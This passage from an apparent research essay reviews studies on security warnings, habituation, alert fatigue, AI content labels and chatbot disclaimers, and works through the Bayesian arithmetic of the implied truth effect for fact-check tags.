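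Both active warnings interrupted people, yet nine of the 20 who used Internet Explorer still entered their details and none of the Firefox users did. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, probably because the browser used a similar page for much less serious problems. One person who ignored it reasoned that since the page offered a way to continue, "it couldn't be that bad". Interruption gets people to look at the warning, but they may still not take it seriously. (The groups were small, and participants saw the warning for the browser they already used, so some of the difference may lie in the people.)

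Wanting to finish the experiment also gives people in a laboratory a reason to continue past warnings. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) avoided this problem by recording how people responded to about 25 million full-page warnings during ordinary browsing. People continued past 7% of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and 23% of Chrome's. For phishing warnings, the figures were 9% and 18%. Browsers have changed, but these rates show that interrupting warnings can work outside the laboratory.

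Warnings about a website's security certificate, which verifies its identity, were less effective. People continued past 33% of them in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one, but the number of clicks doesn't seem to explain the gap. Chrome required more clicks than Firefox for malware and phishing warnings, and its users still continued past those more often. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks past a certificate warning, 84% made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as they have to. Some of the gap has other causes, such as Firefox remembering sites that a user had already accepted while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit.

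At least some people read the warning's main text. Chrome named the specific certificate problem in that text, and users continued past 82% of warnings about an untrusted issuer but only 57% of those about an expired certificate. Firefox named the problem in a second box, where it made little difference to what users did. Users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button for more detail on just 1.6% of certificate warnings.

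### Information or friction

Social media companies were slow to learn from browser warnings. Princeton CITP's *Warnings That Work* (2021) describes new warnings from Facebook and Twitter that closely resembled the ones Facebook had dropped four years earlier. They had small icons and friendly styling, and were placed discreetly below the post.

Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, tested whether the browser designs would do better. They asked 40 students to look up facts on Google and attached disinformation warnings to some of the results. Half of the students saw contextual warnings, with bold text and a red icon beside the search result. The other half saw interstitials, full-page warnings that appeared after they clicked. Each student saw two warnings, for a total of 40 encounters per design.

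Students clicked through 33 of the 40 contextual warnings and 18 of the 40 interstitials. Of the 20 students shown contextual warnings, 13 didn't know they had seen a warning about disinformation. Of those 13, four had noticed nothing and nine had noticed the icon but not the text. All 20 students shown interstitials noticed them, but seven thought the warning was about a virus or some other threat and went back without reading it. Those seven did what the interstitial's designers wanted, but they didn't learn that the warning was about disinformation.

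A second study, with 238 online workers, tested eight interstitials that differed in how much they explained and how threatening they looked. Participants visited another source after 86% of the warnings, but looked at more than one source in 19% of the rounds without a warning.

The content of the warning seemed to matter very little. Among liberal participants, the least informative design, which read only "WARNING: This website is dangerous," scored −1.94 on a scale of understanding from −2 to 2, so nearly everyone misunderstood it. The most informative design, which said that the site contained false or misleading information, scored 1.41. Participants visited another source after 85% of 120 encounters with the first design and 87% of 39 encounters with the second. With samples this small, the comparison could have missed a real difference of ten points in either direction. But even the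 warning that almost nobody understood raised that rate by about 65 points. Fear doesn't explain the rise, because the least frightening designs worked about as well as the most frightening.

That leaves friction, the nuisance of having to deal with a page that is in the way. Kaiser and colleagues see a dilemma here, because a disinformation warning is supposed to help people decide for themselves, and friction changes what they do without helping them decide. I expect friction to be weaker in many real settings than in this study. These participants could easily go back because other search results also contained the answer, whereas someone who wants to read one particular article has much more reason to continue past the warning.

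### Labels on AI images

Origin labels are nearly always passive, and it is harder to measure whether people look at one than whether they click through a full-page warning. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 30 people as they looked at 240 faces, half photographed and half AI-generated, for four seconds each. Each face appeared with "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or no label, regardless of its true origin. The label was a white box in the bottom right corner, far enough from the centre that people had to move their eyes to read it.

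The labels didn't measurably change how soon people first looked at the image or how long they looked at it in total. They hardly changed the number of fixations (the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail) on photographs, but on AI faces they led to about 4% more fixations, each about 5% shorter. People seem to have spread the same viewing time over more places, one of which was presumably the label. But the researchers measured gaze over the image as a whole, so they can't say how long anyone looked at the label.

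The brain recordings suggest that people first registered the label and then compared it with the face. An early response, associated with noticing something relevant or unexpected, tended to be larger when there was a label. A slightly later response, associated with revising an impression, tended to be larger when the label was wrong. Both differences were under 0.2 microvolts, and their 95% intervals just included zero, so the evidence is suggestive at best. A longer-lasting response linked to emotion didn't change.

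Mitrevska and colleagues conclude that viewers have little basis for rejecting a wrong label, because the face doesn't reveal its origin. This fits awkwardly with their method, because in a preliminary study they selected AI faces that people reliably recognised as artificial. Viewers' response to wrong labels also makes sense only if they had some idea that the labels were wrong. The task gave people an unusual reason to look at the corner, since they had to judge after every face whether AI had helped to make it. Few people scroll through a feed with that question in mind. The study also didn't test whether the labels affected trust.

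The choice of corner followed *Labeling Synthetic Content*, by Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), who tested ten labels on 911 people. The labels varied in tone, colour and icon, position, and level of detail. Each participant saw four real images and four made or altered with AI, either all with the same label or all without one. Labels made people more likely to believe that AI was involved, and trust in the label depended on its design. Labels didn't significantly change liking, commenting or sharing.

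This experiment is weak evidence about the effect of a label's position. Each design combined several features, so a label that did well in one corner may have done so because of its wording or colour. The experiment also can't show how often people overlook a label, because the researchers excluded participants who failed a question about what the label contained.

Some designers put only a short label on the image and leave the details behind a click, much like the second layer that the European code encourages. *Unspectacular Feed* tests an elaborate version, in which viewers can open a credit history listing the AI tools a creator used, their purpose and the parts of the image they changed. Most of the 15 viewers said that reading the credits didn't take too long and helped them decide how far to trust an image. But a checklist told them to open the credits, so the study can't show how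 many people would do so unprompted. Only 1.6% clicked "Help me understand" in Chrome, which suggests that few would, though browser users wanted to get to a website and may have been less curious than someone looking at a strange photograph.

In 26 of 135 ratings, viewers who read the credits were comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the image's authenticity. One AI image of a world leader averaged 3.53 out of 5 for comfort and 1.73 for trust. That seems a sensible reaction from people who read and understood an honest notice that the picture was fabricated.

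### Whether to make labels larger

The argument for larger labels is that people overlook small passive notices and so learn nothing from them. If a law requires disclosure, a tag that most users miss formally complies but leaves those users uninformed.

The main objection to larger labels is that they also have larger side effects. A label's average effect is the share of users who read it multiplied by its effect on each reader, and salience mainly changes the share. Suppose a label lowers belief in a headline by 10 percentage points among people who read it. If 20% of users read it, average belief falls by 2 points. If a larger label gets 80% to read it, average belief falls by 8 points.

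So making a label larger helps only if the label itself helps the people who read it. Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels lowered belief in true and false headlines alike. If the label in the example works that way, making it larger lowers belief in true headlines by another 6 points and leaves discernment unchanged. A more visible label might also make the unlabelled images around it look more authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan set out to measure this spillover in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*.

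The calculation holds only if a larger label means the same thing to readers as a small one. But a big red label looks like a danger sign, so it may affect each reader more as well as attract more readers.

Larger labels may also discourage disclosure. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with content that carried an AI label, and note that this could deter creators from disclosing AI use. One creator interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* had used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout. The creator had not disclosed the edits, and worried that viewers would think the whole post was AI and scroll past.

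I think the objection succeeds against making every origin label larger, but not against putting a large label on a fabricated video of a politician. Viewers who miss that label may believe the speech took place, so it does each person who reads it a lot of good. A label on an AI-drafted article that an editor has checked does each reader very little good. But varying the size of labels like this requires a judgement about harm, which origin labels were supposed to avoid.

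### Four notices in a chat window

These studies tested browser pages, search results and images, so they apply to chatbots only by analogy. The analogy is closer for some notices than for others.

A grey footer is much like a browser's padlock icon, which users seldom look for. It is also less conspicuous than the contextual warning in the search experiment, which had a red icon and appeared beside only some results. Few users probably read the footer in any given conversation, even before they get used to seeing it. There is little reason to make it larger, since it is the same under right and wrong answers.

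Almost anyone who reads an answer will see a hedge in its first sentence. But an opening hedge needs to name the claim it applies to. If the peace lily answer began with "I'm not sure about this", the cat owner might also doubt the sentence about true lilies, which is correct and more important.

A hedge in the last sentence does no harm if the uncertain claim is there too, as it was in the original answer, because a reader who stops early misses both. A late hedge can mislead when the chatbot states flatly in its second sentence that one bite doesn't need a vet, then admits four sentences later that it isn't sure. The owner may have stopped reading by then. Internet Explorer's late pop-up failed for a similar reason, and Chrome's certificate warnings suggest that a specific reason for caution works better in the main text than in a second box. Both comparisons support putting the hedge in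 the same sentence as the claim, and putting an uncertain claim near the top if much depends on it, although people read browser warnings and paragraphs differently. Designers could also highlight uncertain words in colour, which would make them more noticeable but wouldn't necessarily help people rely on the answer more wisely.

The browser studies apply most directly to a pop-up before a risky action. If an assistant is about to delete a folder or send a payment, a box that stops it, names the folder or payee, and recommends a choice has most of the features that made active warnings work. The box also does what Egelman and colleagues call failing safely, since a user who closes it without reading still has the folder. A second or third confirmation would probably add little. Because friction deters people whether or not they understand the message, some users will cancel actions they wanted.

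A pop-up would do much less for the cat owner. Her risky action is deciding not to ring the vet, which doesn't require pressing a button in the chat window. The chatbot could put a full-page warning in front of its answer, but if she closed the warning and left, she would know no more about the plant her cat had eaten.

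## Habituation: what repetition does to a notice

Someone who uses a chatbot every day may see its footer several thousand times a year. Most of the experiments on salience recorded only people's first few encounters with a warning, so they can't show whether people keep reading a notice after months of seeing it.

People habituate to a notice when repeated exposure weakens their response to it. *Habituation to pain*, a review of pain research, quotes the standard scientific definition of habituation, "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation". The definition excludes declines caused by tired senses or muscles. Habituation is a very simple kind of learning. Researchers have found it in single-celled organisms as well as in people, according to *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* by Vance, Kirwan and colleagues.

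Habituation also follows some regular patterns, according to *Learning in Plants*. It develops faster when the stimulus is weak or frequent, and it spreads to similar stimuli. The response returns after a long break or after a strong, new stimulus. A small grey notice under every answer is both weak and frequent, so people should habituate to it quickly. Someone who has stopped noticing one chatbot's footer will probably overlook another's too.

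### Why a user might ignore the footer

Suppose our cat owner has asked her chatbot a hundred questions and every answer has seemed right. She no longer checks anything, despite the footer's advice. If she ignores the footer because of the chatbot's good record, she is showing the false-alarm effect, which is lower compliance because earlier warnings proved needless. This isn't habituation in the strict sense, because she learned to ignore the footer from the answers and could have done so even if all hundred footers had looked different.

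She might also ignore the footer because she already knows what it says, or because it is late and she is tired. These explanations can all be true of one person at once, but they call for different remedies:

| Why she ignores the footer | What has happened | What should change her response |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | She has seen the same line many times | A new look, or a long break |
| False-alarm effect | The answers have seemed right | A mistake that she finds out about |
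| Prior knowledge | She already knows that AI makes mistakes | Information she doesn't have, such as which answers to doubt |
| Fatigue | She is tired | Rest |

Researchers can separate habituation from fatigue by changing the stimulus. In an experiment described in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, rats could turn on a light at the front of a chamber, and did so less and less as the session went on. When the light moved to the rear, they became more active again, which tired rats wouldn't have done. Changing the footer's color would be a similar test. A habituated user would notice the footer again and might start checking. The cat owner might notice it too, but carry on as before because she remembers a hundred good answers.

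Her reasoning has some merit. If the chatbot got 3% of such questions wrong, it would have only about a 5% chance of answering a hundred in a row correctly, so a perfect run is decent evidence of a low error rate. But she has rarely checked the answers, so she knows only that she hasn't noticed a mistake, and she may never notice a wrong answer about how long soup keeps. A good record on recipes is also weak evidence that the chatbot is reliable about plant toxins.

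This kind of confidence seems to grow with use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more competent over repeated sessions, whether or not it personalised its responses.

Most evidence on false alarms comes from alarms and vehicles. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the "cry wolf phenomenon", in which operators who often experience false alarms trust the system less and respond more slowly or less often. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers whose first two warnings had been true moved over faster at the third than drivers who had received a false one, and two false alarms slowed drivers no more than one did. The size of the effect is less certain, because *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* cites simulator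 studies in which compliance was similar despite different false alarm rates.

### Habituation in the brain

Habituation is hard to observe directly, because people also ignore warnings for other reasons. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues therefore measured brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015). Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply when people saw a security warning for the second time, and fell further with later exposures. The drop was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time.

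In the later brain scans by Kirwan and colleagues, 22 people saw warnings and software screenshots six times each, mixed with screenshots that appeared only once. In almost every area that responded to repetition, the new images still produced more activity than the last showing of the repeated ones, so tiredness doesn't explain the declining response to repeated images. Activity also rose with repetition in regions associated with mind-wandering.

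*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked habituation over a five-day working week. Fifteen people lay in a scanner for about half an hour a day while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Among other images, they saw 40 warnings, each four times a day. Twenty never changed, and the other 20 varied with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

The average number of eye fixations per warning, a measure of attention, fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, people made on average about 0.76 fewer fixations at a warning's fourth showing than at its first, and they regained about half of that loss (0.37) by the next morning. Varying the warnings slowed the decline within each day by about a third but did not significantly improve the overnight recovery.

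Vance and colleagues infer that habituation is an automatic response, not wilful carelessness. This seems right about attention, and it is a good reason not to blame users. But users whose brains respond less to a warning aren't necessarily less safe. A driver recognises a stop sign with very little effort and still stops. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that users may likewise only glance at a familiar warning because they already know what to do about it. The scans therefore needed a companion study of behaviour.

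### Three weeks of app warnings

In that study, 102 students used an app store on their own Android phones for three weeks. Each weekday they chose, installed and ranked three apps from a new category. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app required. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app whose permissions would let it charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and had quizzed them on the list. They also said, falsely, that they had no connection with the store and couldn't vouch for its apps.

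Students saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day. Some always saw the same design, while others saw a design that changed each time, drawn from 16 variations, half of them animated. The table shows the share of risky apps that students refused.

| Warning design | Start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

In the fixed group, each extra warning lowered the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7%. That effect is too small to notice from one warning to the next, but students saw about 70 warnings each, enough for compliance to fall by 32 percentage points.

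Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some of the decline may be a false-alarm effect. But Vance and colleagues point out that this was equally true of both groups. False alarms therefore can't easily explain why students who saw changing designs ended up 21 points ahead. The changing warnings weren't simply more eye-catching either, since that should have helped from the start, and both groups started at 87%. The 21-point gap is therefore good evidence of habituation. The 11-point fall among students who saw changing designs is harder to interpret, because it could reflect false alarms, boredom with the task, or habituation that the new designs didn't prevent.

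The permissions listed in the warning changed from app to app in both groups, so students who saw the fixed design were ignoring new and important information because the warning looked familiar. This is worse than ignoring a footer, which contains no new information.

The experiment was still artificial in some ways. Students had to install three apps a day and earned money and course credit for taking part, and the forbidden permissions were fictitious. The experiment also lasted only three weeks, which is short compared with years of chatbot use, and even the changing designs became somewhat less effective in that time.

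### Repetition or irrelevance?

People often dismiss warnings even in medical software, where ignoring one can hurt someone. Electronic health records warn doctors about drug interactions and remind them of overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review which found that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides are justified, but some have preceded medication errors and deaths.

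When clinicians ignore alerts, people usually blame "alert fatigue", which could mean two things. Clinicians may stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often, which would be habituation. Or they may receive so many useless alerts that they can't pick out the useful ones. Ancker and colleagues looked for signs of each in three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community clinics in and around New York City. The records covered nearly 1.6 million alerts, about 1.3 million of them reminders about recommended care.

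For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. By this estimate, a clinician would accept about a fifth fewer reminders if 36% were repeats than if 26% were.

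Repeats of this kind are often uninformative as well as familiar. A doctor who has already decided that a patient doesn't need a test learns nothing from a second reminder, and after overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode its repeats 88% of the time. A reminder for a different patient is also familiar, but it conveys something new. Ancker and colleagues tracked six new types of reminder, and acceptance started high and then declined for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients. That decline probably occurred because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. If repetition alone were the problem, acceptance of all six types should have declined as clinicians got used to them.

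This is evidence that irrelevance matters, but only weak evidence against habituation. There were only six types of reminder, and monthly averages would miss a fall in attention at the second exposure, like the one in the brain scans. These clinicians also typically received over 4,000 reminders a year, and habituation spreads to similar stimuli, so they may have been habituated to a new reminder before it first appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

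Removing irrelevant alerts seems to help a little. In another study they cite, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before a hospital retired the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. Staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* also complained that alerts were irrelevant or badly timed, such as one that appears when a doctor opens a patient's chart to do something else.

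### Blanket disclaimers

A chatbot's footer is repetitive and uninformative about the answer above it. Changing its colour or making it jiggle would address only the habituation. The changing app warnings were worth a second look because each one listed different permissions, whereas a jiggling footer only repeats that AI can make mistakes. After a few weeks, a user may well decide that the movement is as uninformative as the words, and by then the footer will have distracted her from a lot of correct answers.

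Most people already seem to know the notice's message, that generative AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking its output, 75% said they checked at least sometimes. That figure may be too high, because people like to appear careful.

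Few of the people who didn't check seemed to have overlooked a warning. Some used AI only for unimportant things, and some thought checking would waste the time AI had saved. One had checked answers at first but became "more trusting" after long use. That person resembles the cat owner, and a brighter footer would probably have little effect on either.

Kelley and colleagues also asked people to highlight the parts of sample notices that they liked or disliked. People preferred advice to check results over general statements that AI makes mistakes. The paper describes the general statements as disliked, although its published ratios put some of them near neutral. Some people wanted to know how to check, which a footer with only the words "Check important information" doesn't explain.

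Preferences are a poor guide to what works, though. People also liked phrases such as "constantly improving", which would reassure them without helping them catch errors. The survey didn't test whether any wording led people to check more. Three of the five authors work for Google, which sells generative AI and might prefer gentler warnings, and the other two work for the research arm of the Ad Council, which produces public-service advertising. None of this makes the answers wrong, but an AI company would find it easy to accept the recommendation to avoid vague, repeated warnings. The stronger argument for that recommendation comes from the alert research, in which no chatbot company had a stake.

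More alarmingly, disclaimers may make people trust AI too much. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, suggests that users may take an admission of fallibility as a sign of honesty, and the paper's subtitle says that disclaimers "create overconfidence". Todkar collected 378 ratings from 52 people, who read short passages on finance, medicine and AI with no disclaimer or with one in small print, in bold, or in a banner at the top.

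The data don't support the title's claim that disclaimers create overconfidence. The study would have to show at least that people trusted passages more with a disclaimer than without one, and it doesn't report that comparison. The evidence for the paradox is a handful of open comments, including one from a person who said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. The position of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 among those who saw the bold version, so it is doubtful that the question measured influence at all. The study also didn't vary how often people saw a disclaimer, so it can't support the paper's suggestion that they had learned to ignore it.

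### Flags on particular answers

Users should be less likely to tune out a notice that appears only when something seems wrong, because they see it less often and it is more likely to be relevant. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested such a notice in *Safety Nudges*, using a browser extension that sends each exchange with ChatGPT or Claude to another company's model for review. If that model detects a problem, such as possibly invented information or unjustified confidence, a small coloured tag appears under the answer, which the user can click for an explanation.

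In a two-week trial, 45 frequent chatbot users had the extension installed. It hid its flags in the first week and showed them in the second. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 agreed that it had made them more aware of potential harms, but their behaviour changed much less. After a flagged answer, users asked for sources, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot 8.7% of the time when the flag was hidden and 10.8% of the time when they could see it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The logs didn't cover checking on other websites, but users didn't report doing more of that in the second week either.

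The flags were also not very selective. The reviewing model flagged 44% of answers in the second week, often for the same concern several turns in a row. Users rated about two-thirds of the flags as helpful and saw the rest as something like false alarms.

The trial provides almost no evidence about habituation. Users saw the flags for only about a week, and the researchers paid them a bonus of up to $40 for rating the flags, which gave them a reason to keep looking that ordinary users wouldn't have. No group went two weeks without visible flags, so some of the change between weeks may have had other causes. Elangovan and colleagues say longer trials are needed to find out whether attention lasts after the novelty wears off.

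### Reminders that a chatbot isn't human

New York and California now require some notices to repeat on companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain something like a personal relationship. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though this is required at most once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

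These reminders are much less frequent than a footer, which should slow habituation. A New Yorker who talks to a companion for an hour each evening would see one a day and need about ten weeks to see as many as the students saw in the app experiment. The overnight gaps would also allow some recovery. But a year of identical notices is still a lot of repetition, so an operator could reasonably vary their design, since the message is simple enough to stay clear when the design changes.

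The false-alarm effect shouldn't arise in the usual way, because the reminder contains no prediction that could fail. The bigger difficulty is that most people who have chosen an AI companion presumably know that it is one, so the reminder can't tell them much. It might still bring the fact to mind at a useful moment, which is the purpose of warnings that Smith proposed for product labels. But in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, nearly everyone who saw an AI label believed it, and the messages persuaded them just as much. Reminding users of a fact they have never doubted may likewise leave their attachment unchanged.

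California's advice to take a break is more promising because it gives the user something to do. It also interrupts a long session, and the browser experiments suggest that an interruption can change behaviour even when people barely read the message. Because the reminders appear every three hours, many conversations will end before the first one, but the young people who do see it are probably among those the law is most intended to help. No published trial appears to have followed companion users through weeks of such reminders, so little direct evidence supports the three-hour interval.

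### Whether to vary a hedge

A cautious chatbot may also repeat a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" dozens of times a day. No long-term study has measured whether people habituate to hedges. The warning experiments give some reason to expect that they do, but people may keep noticing a hedge because it is part of the sentence they came to read.

The students who ignored new permissions in a familiar box give us a reason to vary the wording of notices. Users could learn to ignore a stock opening in the same way. Someone who has read "I'm not sure, but" before a guess about a film's release date may skim past the same words before a guess about a poisonous plant.

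The changing app warnings varied in colour, layout and movement but kept the meaning of the permissions the same, whereas changing the words of a hedge can change its meaning. Suppose a chatbot writes "probably" before claims that turn out right 80% of the time and "possibly" before an equal number that turn out right 40% of the time. An attentive user could learn the difference. If the chatbot chose between the two words at random for variety, claims with either word would be right 60% of the time, and she could learn nothing from the choice of word. Repetition may even help at first. Kirwan and colleagues mention a theory from advertising research that an advertisement benefits from familiarity before it loses its effect. Consistent hedging might go through a similar phase while users learn how often claims with each word are right.

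A chatbot can keep its words for confidence fixed and still vary its notices by stating the particular reason for doubt. It might tell a cat owner, "I'm not sure, because I don't know how much of the leaf she swallowed," or "I'm not sure, because several plants share this name." The notices differ because the reasons do, and the owner also learns what to find out next.

The clinic data suggest another remedy, hedging less often. Each needless hedge adds to the repetition and makes the next one look less relevant. But a chatbot that drops hedges only so that users keep noticing the rest will leave some wrong answers unmarked, so the benefit depends on how well it can identify which of its claims are likely to be wrong.

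## Implied truth: what readers infer from a missing label

Cutting back on notices so that people keep noticing them may also lead people to draw wrong conclusions about whatever is left unmarked. Suppose the cat owner's social network has put a "False" tag on three posts about pet care in her feed, but not on a fourth, which claims that milk cures lily poisoning. She might assume that someone checked the claim and found nothing wrong with it, when nobody has checked it.

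In the implied truth effect, readers take a missing warning as a sign that a claim is true. Similarly, in the implied authenticity effect, a picture without an AI label seems more likely to be real because other pictures have one. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised this worry, calling it the "implied un-manipulated effect". A chatbot's footer can't cause either effect because it appears under every answer. But hedging some sentences might make the unhedged ones seem certain.

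### The argument from Bayes' rule

Suppose a feed has 200 posts, half of them false. Fact-checkers tag 30 of the 100 false posts and none of the true ones. That leaves 170 untagged posts, 100 of them true. A reader who knows these figures but can't judge a post by its content should raise her estimate of the chance that it is true from 50% to 59% when she sees no tag.

Bayes' rule gives the answer for any level of coverage. Let t be the share of false posts that checkers tag. The chance that a post is false and has no tag is ½ × (1 − t), and the chance that it is true and has no tag is ½. Dividing the chance of a false untagged post by the chance of any untagged post gives:

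P(false, given no tag) = (1 − t) / (2 − t)

| Share of false posts with a tag | Belief that an untagged post is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 3% | 51% |
| 30% | 59% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 80% |

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general model that allows for mistakes by fact-checkers. In that model, too, a missing tag raises belief whatever the reader thought beforehand. A perfectly rational reader would therefore show the effect, so it doesn't require bias or carelessness.

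A reader would show the implied truth effect only if she knew that the platform tags false posts, thought that it tags many of them, and treated a missing tag as evidence that a post is true. Each of these conditions is open to doubt.

People often overlook small passive notices, and someone who has never noticed a tag can't conclude anything from its absence. In focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held before their survey, some of the 18 participants had never heard of AI labels. Experiments largely avoid this problem by showing people several tags within a few minutes, so they may overstate the implied truth effect in an ordinary feed.

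Users may also doubt that labels are widely applied. In the survey, 67% of the people who had seen only correct labels thought some AI images had gone unlabelled, though the question may have suggested this to them. If readers think fact-checkers catch only 3% of false posts, a missing label should raise their belief in a post by less than one percentage point.

The last condition is the hardest to test. Readers may judge a post on its content and never ask why it has no tag. When Pennycook and colleagues asked some participants in their first experiment about untagged headlines, 21.5% said they had thought fact-checkers had verified them. That minority is large enough to produce a small average effect.

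### Two experiments with fact-check tags

In that first experiment, run in mid-2017, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half saw no tags. The others saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", Facebook's wording at the time, on six of the false headlines.

On a scale from 0 to 1, average belief in false headlines was 0.220 in the group that saw no tags. In the group that saw tags, it was 0.187 for tagged false headlines and 0.229 for untagged ones. Average belief in true headlines, which were never tagged, was 0.530 in the group without tags and 0.542 in the group with them. The tags lowered belief in the headlines they marked by about 0.03 and raised belief in the rest by about 0.01.

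These effects are tiny. The tags covered half of the false headlines, so an ideal reader with no other information would have raised her belief in the untagged headlines by 17 percentage points. But participants didn't know what share of false headlines was tagged, and Pennycook and colleagues think many may have missed or misunderstood the tag.

The second experiment, in 2019, used much more noticeable tags. In it, 1,568 Americans who said they would be willing to share political content on social media saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said whether they would consider sharing each one. One group saw no tags. Another saw the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture on three-quarters of the false stories. A third group saw those stamps and also "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true stories. The table gives the share of stories that people would consider sharing.

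| Type of story | No tags | "FALSE" tags only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, tagged | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, untagged | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, tagged | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, untagged | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

With "FALSE" tags only, people were much less willing to share the tagged stories but more willing to share the four untagged false ones. Adding "TRUE" tags removed this spillover, as the model predicts. If checkers tag both true and false stories, a missing tag can mean only that nobody has checked the story. In the feed of 200 posts, if checkers tagged 30 true posts as well as 30 false ones, 70 of each would remain untagged, and an untagged post would be as likely to be false as any post was before tagging.

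Participants' reports of their reasoning fit this explanation. In the group with "FALSE" tags only, 38.3% said they thought fact-checkers had verified the untagged stories, compared with 16.0% of the group that also saw "TRUE" tags.

The 38.3% had good reason to trust untagged stories, even though the researchers had told everyone that unchecked stories would have no tag. The researchers had also said that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. Of the 20 untagged stories, 16 were true.

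With no tags, the average person would consider sharing 4.8 of the 16 false stories and 6.5 of the 16 true ones, based on multiplying the percentages in the table by the number of stories. With "FALSE" tags only, the figures were 3.4 and 7.1, and with both kinds of tag they were 2.7 and 6.9. Overall, the tags reduced the number of false stories people would consider sharing and increased the number of true ones, even though people became more willing to share the false stories that went untagged.

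"TRUE" tags did more than the model predicts. People shared untagged stories less than the group that saw no tags did, by about 3 percentage points for false stories and 6 for true ones. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that concern for reputation may make people reluctant to share a story that lacks approval when others have it, whatever they think of its accuracy.

### How many false stories need a tag

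A platform that tags only a few false stories might do more harm than good. In the second experiment, a tag lowered willingness to share a false story by 13.7 points (from 29.8% to 16.1%), and a missing tag raised it by 6.4 points (from 29.8% to 36.2%). If a platform tags a share c of its false stories, the average change in points is −13.7c + 6.4(1 − c). Sharing therefore falls on average only if c is greater than 6.4 / (13.7 + 6.4), or about 32%.

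Pennycook and colleagues similarly estimate about one-third. The break-even point seems lower for belief than for sharing, since the same calculation using the first experiment's accuracy ratings for false headlines gives 21%.

Actual coverage can be far lower than either figure. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported in September 2026 that crowdsourced fact-checks on Instagram covered 3% of the posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. By the formula, 3% coverage would raise the average willingness to share false stories by 5.8 points, which would mean Instagram's fact-checks were doing considerable harm.

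But the calculation assumes that the spillover stays at 6.4 points however many false stories are tagged, which is hard to believe. Pennycook and colleagues measured it with three-quarters of false stories tagged, after telling people how many headlines fact-checkers had examined. By Bayes' rule, a missing tag should raise belief in a story by 30 points at that level of coverage, but by less than one point at 3%. If the spillover on sharing shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 0.2 points, and the effect of tagging 3% of false stories would outweigh it.

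A reader who knows what share of false posts get tagged should never believe false posts more on average because of the tags. In the feed of 200 posts, she would give the 30 tagged false posts a 0% chance of being true and the other 70 a 59% chance. Her average for all 100 false posts would be 41%, down from 50% before the tags appeared.

Harm arises when readers overestimate how many false posts are tagged. Suppose a reader of the same feed thinks checkers have tagged 60% of false posts when they have tagged only 30%. She will believe the untagged posts at 71%, and her average belief in false posts will be back at 50%, the same as without tags. If half of all posts are false and readers fully trust the tags, this happens whenever they think coverage is twice what it is.

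At 3% coverage, a reader would only have to believe that coverage was 7% to cross that line, but such a small mistake would do negligible damage. A reader who thought coverage was 75% would be badly misled, giving nearly every false post an 80% chance of being true. Finding out what coverage users of real platforms assume would therefore be more useful than measuring the spillover again in a laboratory.

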